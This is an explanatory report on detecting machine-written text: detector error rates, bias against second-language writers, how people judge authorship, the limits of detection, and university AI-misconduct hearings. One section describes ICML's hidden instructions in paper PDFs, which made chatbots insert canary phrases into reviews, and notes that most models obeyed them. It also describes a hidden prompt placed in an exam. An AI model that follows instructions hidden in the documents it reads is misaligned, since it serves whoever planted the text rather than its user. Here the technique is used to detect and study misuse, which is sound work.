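Six months later, the method worked about as well as a specialised detector. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a single prompt and one document at a time, with no web access. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

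Chatbots can often also identify which company's model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 did so for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. It rarely identified the exact model.

Unlike most detectors, a chatbot also gives reasons, which readers can check but should not simply trust. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the era of language models. When it used this argument about human drafts that a model had reworded, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Yet changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026 altered almost none of its verdicts. The model may have reached its judgement on other grounds and cited the date to justify it.

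### Error rates in recent tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, independently tested three commercial detectors and an older open one. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set.

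Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on text from newer models, namely Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human passages, about 500 words each, came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all writing before 2022. The machine passages in the table below came from basic prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

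Desai and colleagues ran the largest test, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, with an average length of about 750 words. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, so the test is not fully independent.

| Test | Detector | Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0.5 | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
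| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0.5 | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | Default verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | Default verdict | 0% | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | Default verdict | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0.5 | 0% | About 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.5 | 0.01% | About 3% |

The ranges in Jabarian and Imas's rows span the results for the four models that wrote the passages. The open detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold, so using a free tool of that age to accuse anyone would do more harm than good.

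Jabarian and Imas also report that Originality.ai missed less machine text, at most 4.5% in any genre, when they used the test results to choose the best threshold for each genre. That threshold was 0.0032 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. A school or publisher could not have known these values in advance, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide to how well the detector would work for them.

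A measured rate of 0% is also weaker evidence when the sample is small. Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, and finding none in 1,992 with a rate of up to about 0.15%. Larger samples suggest that Pangram's rate is lower than that. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. That fits the company's own claim, which The Decoder reported, of about one error per 24,000 documents.

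Those low rates apply to the detectors' firmest label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold, and counting "mixed" verdicts also raised Pangram's sharply. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as an accusation is using a much less reliable test than the one advertised.

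Detectors miss more machine text when a model imitates a particular person. Epoch AI gave each model samples of an author's work and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three missed between 24% and 29%, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations. Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections would lower the overall miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

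Very short texts are also harder. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human texts in any one genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero missed 44% of Claude Opus 4's short news items and Pangram missed 22%, though there were so few items that one mistake changed the rate by 11 percentage points. Pangram (2026) set a minimum of 75 words for version 3.1 of its detector. Watermark tests also struggle with short texts, and *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (Uchendu, 2026) found that post-hoc detectors did better on them.

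Detection results for English prose don't carry over to all other text. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine-written texts in a non-English collection, and an open detector caught 36%, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Mathematical proofs leave a writer little freedom of wording, and in *SnapJudge* (2026) the best of several simple classifiers caught only 31% of proofs by leading models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

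### Text that a model has edited

A detector that separates purely human from purely machine writing almost perfectly may still give erratic answers about human drafts that a model has polished. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts to which Llama 2, an open model, had made extremely minor edits. ZeroGPT flagged 32% of these texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

Later results for scientific abstracts are similar. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, at a threshold of 0.5. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Both detectors missed nearly all of the fully machine-written abstracts that had been disguised with software, so writers who edited honestly were more likely to be flagged than those who deliberately disguised machine text.

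*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested how often Pangram mistakes machine-rewritten abstracts for human writing. The study used 400 abstracts rewritten by each of several model versions, and counted a miss only when Pangram called a text fully human. Pangram missed 26.5% in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, with large differences between model versions. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The same version of Pangram had missed none of Epoch AI's passages generated from basic prompts.

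Pangram flagged between 55% and 80% of the AI-edited abstracts in both studies. Most of those flags are false alarms if a journal allows language editing, but if it bans rewriting, the unflagged abstracts are missed detections. The two studies involved different amounts of editing, but neither a 20% nor an 80% flag rate can be called good until someone has decided which edits should be flagged.

Pangram's developers have responded by grading how much a model helped with a text. They had three commercial models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". They then compared each edited text with its original to measure how much the model had changed, and trained the detector on that amount. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Pangram's published scale classes a text as human up to 0.25, lightly assisted up to 0.5, moderately assisted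 up to 0.75, and AI above that.

Chatbots have the same difficulty. In Desai and colleagues' sample, the strongest models correctly classified 96–99% of fully machine-written texts but only 77–81% of human drafts that a model had reworded. Their benchmark labels any text that has passed through a model as machine-written, though in one collection the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram uses a less strict definition, so the researchers did not score it on these texts. Many of the chatbots' supposed errors may be texts that a reader would also have called human.

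### People writing in a second language

Hans and colleagues report that, in a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). A likely explanation is that people with a limited vocabulary use common words in familiar patterns, which a language model can easily predict, so their writing has low perplexity.

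Newer detectors have done much better on the same kind of writing. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of Pangram's training data, and the detector flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by undergraduates in Asia. An updated GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays in late 2023, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" isn't counted as a flag. All these figures come from Pangram's developers, who had included 165,000 other texts by learners in their pool of human writing.

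Binoculars also did well on essays from an online forum for English learners. Hans and colleagues tested the essays in their original form and with corrected grammar, and Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of each set. If simple or faulty English had been causing false alarms, correcting the grammar should have changed the accuracy.

Some detectors, however, are still biased against non-native writers of English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested a range of detectors on academic writing by non-native authors from 2018–2022. Some flagged fewer than 1% of the texts and others nearly all of them. The worst relied on how predictable the individual tokens were, while methods that compare likelihoods, as Binoculars does, had false-positive rates close to zero. Geng and Poibeau cite a study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English.

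It is therefore wrong to say that AI detectors in general flag half of all non-native writers, but the problem may not be over. A school needs results for the detector it uses, tested on writing like its students'. Translation is also a risk. When Pangram released its May 2026 update, it noted a slight rise in false positives on human text that had been put through Google Translate.

### How well people do

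Most people cannot recognise machine text reliably, but those who use language models heavily for writing often can. Russell and colleagues hired nine native English speakers to judge whether articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had written the rest for the same headlines. The four readers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

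The other five used models regularly for writing and editing. On the same 60 articles, they caught 93% of the machine texts and flagged 3.3% of the human ones. They then judged 240 more, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro and some that the researchers had altered to make detection harder. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a machine text misclassified as human.

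In their explanations, the experienced readers cited words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any unusual word and of a neutral tone, so they mistook many human texts for machine text. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true.

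The experts were much less reliable individually than as a group. One caught every article by Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro. Another, who had no experience with Claude, flagged 30% of the human articles as machine-written in the batch that included Claude's. A teacher or editor who is considered good at spotting AI text may be as unreliable as either of them, and wouldn't know without a test. The human articles were professionally edited journalism, so the results don't show how often the same readers would wrongly accuse a student or someone writing in a second language.

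A panel is affordable for a few important cases. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a vote of five cost $10. Software is far cheaper for large numbers of texts. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

### Whether detection has to fail

Some researchers argue that post-hoc detection must stop working as models learn to write like people. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a proof based on the total variation distance between human and machine text, or TV. This is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its true-positive and false-positive rates. It is 1 if the two kinds of text never overlap and 0 if they are identical. For every possible detector,

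AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where AUROC is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one. With a TV of 0.9, the limit is 0.995. With 0.5 it is 0.875, and with 0.1 it is 0.595, barely better than a coin toss. No amount of training can get round this.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) accepts the formula but replies that TV grows with the amount of text the tester has, so enough text will reveal any difference that remains between machine and human writing. If a model uses a certain construction in 55% of its sentences and people use it in 45% of theirs, TV is 0.1 for one sentence. For 100 independent sentences it is about 0.68, which raises the limit to 0.95, and for 400 it is about 0.96, which raises the limit to 0.999.

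The sentences in an essay are not independent, because they share a topic and a writer. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, notes that the reply also covers dependent samples, though a tester generally needs more of them. A platform can pool hundreds of posts from one account, but a teacher usually has only one essay and can't ask for a longer one afterwards.

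Both results are correct, but their practical effect depends on how much human and machine writing differ. For ordinary prompts, they still differ a lot. Models have become much more capable since 2023, yet in the 2026 tests the best detectors catch at least 97% of their plain output while flagging almost no human text. The theorem rules out such accuracy when the two kinds of text overlap heavily. Developers train models to be helpful and clear, which gives them a recognisable style that few people share.

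The evidence for pessimism about detection comes from cases where machine text differs less from human writing. In Epoch AI's test, the share of machine texts missed rose from about 1% or less to between 10% and 18% when models imitated a particular author. Short passages, mathematical proofs and lightly edited drafts are also hard to detect, because they contain fewer differences to find. Geng and Poibeau suggest that the researchers disagree less about the mathematics than about how people will use the models and how much they will edit the output.

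But a detector's failure is weak evidence that detection is impossible. Binoculars caught only 10% of the o1-pro articles at its strict setting, while Pangram and four of the five expert readers each caught at least 90% of them. Pangram's misses in early 2026 fell after retraining, so the newest models' text had been distinguishable all along. For a well-imitated style, the best current detectors may be close to the theoretical limit or far from it, and only a better detector could show which.

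## Deciding whether a student or a reviewer used AI

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay has to decide whether the student broke a rule, and no detector measures that. The institution needs a rule that students knew beforehand, evidence, a threshold, a hearing, a decision with reasons and a route of appeal. Courts and ombudsmen that found fault with AI misconduct cases in 2025 and 2026 mostly objected to how the institution had treated the student, without deciding whether the detector had been right.

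### Stating what is allowed

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. According to its *Casework note*, universities must make clear which uses of AI they accept and which they treat as misconduct, and they will often need to supplement a general policy with more detailed guidance for a particular course or module.

Grammarly is a popular writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. The *Advisory* from Mount Royal University in Canada points out that most students cannot easily tell where one function ends and the other begins. Yet Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, acknowledges that its detector will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who had used Grammarly believing that the university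 allowed it for people writing in a second language. The university dismissed this account without explanation, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), and the OIA upheld the student's complaint in full.

A rule against "using AI" would not have helped that student. A more useful rule specifies which tasks are allowed. It might let students use a model to correct spelling and grammar but not to rewrite paragraphs, and allow translation if they also hand in the original draft. It should also say whether students have to declare their use of AI. In another case, a student admitted during an oral examination that AI had helped to write a dissertation. The university had provided a form for declaring this and the student had not included it, so the OIA did not uphold the complaint.

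Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) describes a September 2026 inquiry in which a five-member committee compared the provost's published writing with the AI rules of the publications that had printed it. The committee concluded that he had used AI to meaningfully alter his writing, which broke at least one publication's rule. It also found that he had not disclosed his use of AI to a national newspaper that required disclosure, and had not been forthcoming about it afterwards. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reports that one of the pieces was a guest column in the *Washington Post* about AI cheating.

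### Evidence besides a detector score

*Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the Dartmouth committee drew on the provost's available chat logs, which can show directly what someone asked a model to do. The committee did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to reach its findings. The provost resigned on 28 October, a day after the date on the committee's report.

Teachers rarely have a student's chat logs, but they can check whether the sources in a paper exist, and language models sometimes invent sources. Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, describes a law student whose university dismissed him after an investigator concluded that he had generated parts of his thesis with AI and copied other parts without acknowledgement. The student argued in court that detection software was unreliable, but an expert appointed by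 the appeal court found that the thesis cited judicial rulings that were nonexistent or incorrectly presented. On 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld the dismissal, holding that doubts about detectors did not invalidate this other evidence. Citing an invented ruling is a serious fault in a law thesis whether a person or a model invented it, so the university's case did not depend entirely on proving that a model was the source.

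False references can also have an innocent explanation. In one OIA case, Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, and some of the references appeared to be made up. The student blamed careless note-taking across many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the references as a strong sign of AI use and gave a failing grade. When the OIA questioned whether the university had engaged with the student's evidence, it conceded that its decision lacked detail and agreed to consider the case again.

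A teacher's own judgement is harder to assess as evidence. In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, took an exam that allowed course materials but prohibited AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that four graders became suspicious, and that one of them put the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. Yang denied the allegation in a 35-page response. After a hearing, a university panel decided unanimously that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise machine writing and did not rely on detector evidence. It also counted irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony against him. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

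The appeal court considered whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, a much easier test to pass than a fresh review of the question. Its ruling therefore doesn't establish how well the graders could spot AI. Confidence is a poor guide to that ability, since the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study were confident but did little better than chance. The testimony and the sources were better evidence because Yang could answer them point by point.

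### Choosing a threshold and reading a flag

Before using a detector, an institution should estimate how many honest students it would wrongly flag at the chosen threshold. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026) does this for Washington State University, where Turnitin checked 148,547 pieces of work in the autumn of 2024. Turnitin claims a false-positive rate of 1–2%. Davis calculated that even a 1% rate would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 pieces. This assumes that people wrote practically all of the work; if a model wrote a tenth of it, the number falls to 1,337. A detector with an error rate of one in 10,000, roughly what recent tests of Pangram suggest for ordinary English prose, would have wrongly flagged about 15.

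How much to trust a flag also depends on the base rate. The table uses the same 1,000 essays and 90% true-positive rate as before, and adds a detector with far fewer false alarms.

| Machine-written essays | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | About 0.1 | 99% |

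Most Canadian universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means asking whether the student more likely than not did it. Mount Royal University argues that a detector score cannot meet this standard. The arithmetic alone doesn't support that, because in two of the three rows a flagged student is well over 50% likely to have cheated. But a university seldom knows which row applies, because it doesn't know how many students in the class cheated, and published error rates may not hold for its own students. Even in the first row, the detector flagged nine innocent students along with the 90 guilty ones, and only further evidence about each student could separate them.

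Multiplying odds shows roughly how much that further evidence matters. A flag from this test is 90 times as likely for a machine-written essay as for a human one (90% divided by 1%). If the odds that a machine wrote the essay were 1 to 99 before the test, a flag raises them to 90 to 99. Suppose the essay also cites a book that doesn't exist, and that this happens in 20% of machine-written essays and 1% of human ones. That multiplies the odds by another 20, to about 18 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. Multiplying is only valid if the two pieces of evidence are independent among machine-written essays and also among human ones. A second detector trained on similar texts is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, so a second flag adds much less evidence.

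With the best detectors, human drafts edited by a model are a bigger problem than false flags on purely human essays. Suppose a model wrote 10 of the 1,000 essays and polished the grammar of another 200, which the school allows. In a 2025 test, Pangram flagged 43% of human texts that had extremely minor edits by a model. At that rate, it would flag 86 of the polished essays, along with 9 of the 10 the model wrote. Nine out of ten flags would fall on students who had followed the rule, even if hardly any unedited human essays were flagged. Current versions rate how much a model helped, which should reduce the problem if the teacher reads the rating and the school has decided which ratings matter.

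Many teachers have had to set their own threshold. In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, Collins (2026) describes paying for the detector Pangram and running every essay in an ethics course through it. Students whose essays it marked as at least 60% AI-generated could rewrite them or accept a C. Some protested passionately that they had written every word, and Collins began to look into the detector's accuracy. The 60% refers to the share of the text marked as AI-generated, not the chance that the student cheated. There is also no particular reason for penalties to start at 60%.

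### Testing the same student many times

A student who submits 40 essays during a degree gives a detector 40 chances to be wrong. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. About 6% of honest students would be flagged twice or more. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance of even one false flag over the same 40 essays is only 0.4%.

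The errors may well not be independent, because the same person wrote all 40 essays, and an unusually predictable style could trigger the detector repeatedly. If 1,000 honest students each face an independent 1% risk on every essay, about 330 will have at least one false flag. If the detector instead never errs for 950 of them but flags 20% of the essays by the other 50, the average rate is still 1%. Both cases produce about 400 false flags, but in the second they all fall on those 50 students, at about eight each.

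An autistic student made this argument to the OIA in a case it published in July 2025. The university's software had flagged an essay, and the student pointed out that it had also flagged an earlier one, which the university had then accepted as the student's own. A second flag could equally be a sign of repeated cheating or of repeated errors by the software, and a disciplinary panel can't tell which by running the software again. The OIA upheld the complaint for other reasons, mainly that the panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes and had relied on evidence it never shared. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

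### A watermark in an edited or translated draft

Watermark tests avoid much of this difficulty because they check for a key regardless of style. False alarms on different essays should then be nearly independent, if the tester counts repeated phrases only once. At a false-positive rate of 1%, two particular essays by an honest student would both test positive about one time in 10,000. A strong positive result is therefore good evidence against a student who denies that Claude, for example, had anything to do with the text.

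A watermark is weak evidence of what Claude did. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out that the same watermark would appear in an essay Claude generated from the assignment instructions and in a researcher's own ideas that Claude had put into fluent English. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* adds that quoted passages can carry the watermark into another document, so an essay about chatbots might test positive because of the examples it quotes.

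If a student drafts an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the watermark may be as strong as if Claude had written the essay from a one-line prompt. An instructor can tell the two cases apart by looking at the Portuguese draft, especially if its file history shows it growing over several days. Whether the student did anything wrong depends on the course's rule about translation.

When AI proofreads a text, only its corrections contain the watermark, so a strong positive across a whole essay is unlikely if the student only used AI to fix a few commas. It would be consistent with a request to "improve" the draft, which can replace most of the words while keeping the argument. The teacher should ask to see the earlier draft before deciding which happened. A negative result is weak evidence that the student didn't use AI, since they may have used another company's model or revised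 the text heavily.

### The hearing, the decision and the appeal

To give the student a fair chance to answer, the OIA says the university should tell them in writing what it suspects and why, and share all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, before the meeting. The burden of proof is on the university. The university should also consider whether disability or a second language might have made the writing look suspicious or affected how the student understood the rule. If the panel finds misconduct, it should explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough.

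Adelphi University in New York did several of these things badly, and in January 2026 a court annulled its decision against a student. Orion Newby, a first-year, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from a university support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it zero and reported Newby, who said he had used Grammarly but AI had not written the essay. Newby's parents ran two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer found a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop.

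The professor then e-mailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Newby appealed to the officer who had issued the finding, and the officer refused the appeal. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the professor's e-mail at the very least undermined the accusation. The judge also found that the university had denied Newby the adviser its own code promised and had failed to consider the two other detector results. She added that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful. The court ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

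According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was reliable, and that the professor had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of grading thousands of papers. The court did not decide whether Turnitin was reliable or whether Newby had used AI. The two scores of 0% didn't prove his innocence, because a detector also gives a low score to machine text that it misses. But those scores completely contradicted the first detector's result, so the officer needed some other reason to trust that result.

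Yang's case had the opposite outcome, partly because the university had followed its procedures more closely. He had detailed notice, an advocate, a full hearing with cross-examination, and an appeal. LCW's *Federal court upholds university’s disciplinary process in AI misconduct case* reports that in October 2025 a federal court found this enough to satisfy due process. Neither court decided who wrote the disputed work. Courts in such disputes mainly review whether the institution followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision, so an innocent student who received a fair hearing may still lose.

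### Hidden instructions in conference papers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried a way of catching AI use that doesn't examine style. Researchers who submit papers to large conferences often have to review other people's, and some have begun to let a chatbot do it. ICML offered two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said that either would do.

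The organisers then gave every submitted paper's PDF a hidden instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. Human readers would not see the instruction, but a chatbot given the file would read it. The organisers drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both appeared in a review under Policy A, somebody checked the review by hand, in case the reviewer was pointing out the hidden text.

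The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its protection against false accusations depends on the organisers' random draw, not on any assumption about how people write. Suppose an honest review happens to contain 10 of the 170,000 phrases. Those 10 phrases form 45 of the roughly 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance that one of them is the pair hidden in that paper is about 3 in a billion. This chance is no higher for a reviewer who writes exactly like a chatbot, whom an ordinary detector might flag every year.

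A conference that checks thousands of reviews also needs to limit the chance of making even one false accusation, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. In the simpler version with one hidden phrase per paper, Rao and colleagues count how often any candidate phrase occurs across all the reviews, and require

(total occurrences) / (number of candidate phrases) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable chance of one or more false accusations. One of their lists had 109,989 invented citations, such as a random surname and year. If 10,000 human reviews contained 50 of these between them by coincidence, the chance of accusing anybody wrongly would be at most 50/109,989, or about 0.05%. If the total is too high, the organisers exclude some phrases or reviews before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. A standard correction, which divides α equally among the reviews, can be so strict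 that it never flags anything. In tests on more than 10,000 reviews, Rao and colleagues' own method produced no false positives.

For ICML, Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. They found 795 reviews that violated the policy, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers under submission, and the conference rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. It deleted the reviews that broke the policy, and it removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, along with all their other reviews.

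The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method works mainly on people who give a chatbot the whole PDF and copy out its answer. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Still, a match was about as strong as statistical evidence gets that a particular reviewer had broken Policy A, because the reviewer had agreed to a complete ban. Under Policy B, the same match would not have shown whether the model had written the review or polished it. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, required disclosure in 2026 instead of offering a ban, so a match there would only have been a reason to investigate further.

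Some researchers dislike the method. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a critic named Atito called it a "poor mechanism" that blamed reviewers for larger problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, replied that hidden prompts were feasible and had overwhelming support from researchers. Rejecting a paper for one reviewer's conduct also punished authors whom nobody had accused. A violation may affect a reviewer elsewhere too, because under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference collects the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may share them with other conferences or journals on request.

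Teachers have borrowed the idea of a hidden prompt. Michelle (2026), in *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm*, reports that a professor in Mississippi hid one in a summer exam. A classroom version doesn't automatically have ICML's guarantee. If the teacher picks a word that suits the topic, honest students may use it too. A screen reader may also read the hidden line aloud to a blind student, who could reasonably take it for part of the question.

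### Dropping the detector or keeping it as a deterrent

Washington State cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 and kept the plagiarism checker. Davis cited the expected number of false flags, students' distress and anger, and the fact that only instructors could see the detector's output, which gave students no chance to raise a problem first. From 2023 to 2025, the university's hearing boards found students not responsible in 33% of AI cases because the instructor's only evidence was a detector result. Some of those students may have used AI, but the university put all of them through a hearing on evidence that its own boards considered inadequate.

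Davis lists six other American universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases: Berkeley, Colorado State, Indiana, Michigan State, Oregon State and the University of Washington. The University of Cape Town decided in 2025 to disable it, and Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) welcomed the decision because false positives had left students afraid. Many institutions still use it. Turnitin's chief product officer has acknowledged that scores should not be the only basis for misconduct proceedings, but HEPI says they often are in British universities.

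Some Washington State staff objected to losing the detector mid-semester. A complaint in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) points out that some programmes can replace essays with in-person assessment but others cannot. Without a detector, the programmes that cannot may lose most of their chance of noticing AI use.

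The case for using detectors as a deterrent is stronger than it looks from their error rates on a single essay. If a detector catches 30% of disguised machine-written essays, a student who submits ten has a 97% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the misses are independent. They may not be, because a student who finds a way to avoid detection will probably use it again. Students who know that a flag leads to questions about their work also have a reason to write it themselves, even if the university never punishes anyone based on a flag alone.

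How much detectors deter AI use is unclear. A good test would compare AI use at similar universities before and after one of them switched its detector off. At ICML, hundreds of reviewers broke a rule they had accepted while a check was publicly known to exist, but nobody knows how many others the check discouraged. Detection can also encourage students to use software that disguises machine text, and it then disproportionately catches people who were careless or who edited openly.

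Punishing an individual requires stronger evidence than deterrence does. A policy that is worthwhile on average can still be wrong about a particular student, who then bears all the harm. A university can pursue both aims if a flag leads only to a conversation about the work, and a penalty requires evidence that the student can examine and answer. Washington State already barred cases that rested on a detector alone, but instructors still brought them, so a university that keeps its detector has to stop such cases before they reach a hearing. It must also make sure that the conversation isn't itself a penalty, as it may be when a student has to choose between rewriting an essay and accepting a C.

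### Oral examinations, supervised writing and drafts

Universities can avoid some disputes by changing how they assess students. Davis recommends the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which separates assessments that are secure against AI from those where students may use it. For suspicious work already submitted, the usual alternatives are an oral examination, often called a viva, and records of how the student wrote it.

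| Method | What it can establish | How it can mislead | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral examination | Whether the student understands the work | Nerves, a second language or a long delay can look like ignorance | Little, unless someone records it or the student has to explain an illness or disability |
| Supervised writing | What the student can write unaided | It tests speed more than research or revision | Almost nothing on paper, but remote supervision may film the student's home |
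| Drafts and version history | How the text developed | A student who drafted elsewhere and pasted the text in looks suspicious | Abandoned ideas, working hours and other people's comments |
| Keystroke records | When the student typed, paused, deleted or pasted | Someone can retype a chatbot's answer, and dictation looks unusual | A minute-by-minute record of work, and a typing rhythm that may identify the person |
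| Chat logs | What the student asked a model to do | They may be incomplete | Anything else the student asked |

A viva collects the least data but needs careful timing. The international student who had used Grammarly also told the OIA that the viva was so long after submission that it had affected their recall. A student may also have studied a machine-written essay well enough to discuss it, so a good performance doesn't prove authorship. A hearing can also intrude on a student's privacy in ways unrelated to software. The student whose style had triggered the detector twice felt obliged to explain an absence from the panel by describing anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement.

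Drafts are better evidence of how someone worked. Collins had required an earlier class to submit essays through Google Docs, so that the version history would show large blocks of pasted text. The first ten essays were all mostly pasted in, which alone could have meant that the students had drafted them in another program. Only six students from three sections responded to a request for an explanation, and one of those responses looked machine-written too. The OIA advises universities that rely on a file's history to explain what they think the data shows and let the student respond.

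Turnitin offers a more thorough version, in which students compose in its software and markers can see the timeline and conditions of the writing. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* reports that the company "may use anonymised student submissions" to improve its detection and assessment tools. Turnitin says it limits use of the data and secures access to it. An essay about the writer's own life may still identify them after their name is removed. Ordinary detectors raise a similar problem. Davis warned instructors that sending student work to an outside detector could infringe students' intellectual property and violate the American law protecting educational records.

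Students' privacy therefore depends heavily on when a university collects evidence. If it asks for notes and drafts only after a specific suspicion, it sees the working habits of a few students, who can choose what to show. If it requires everyone to write inside monitoring software, it records thousands of honest students to have evidence against the few it may later accuse. A supervised essay or a short viva for the whole class would give the university some assurance about every student without recording how anyone writes at home.

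## Finding machine-written propaganda and fake news

Someone looking for machine-written propaganda often has only an article under a false name, or thousands of posts with no obvious connection, whereas a university that suspects an essay can question the student who submitted it. The work divides into three tasks: judging a single article, uncovering a coordinated campaign, and measuring how much of a stream of text is machine-written. Text detection has been most useful for measurement. Investigators have uncovered recent campaigns mainly by other means.

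### Judging one article

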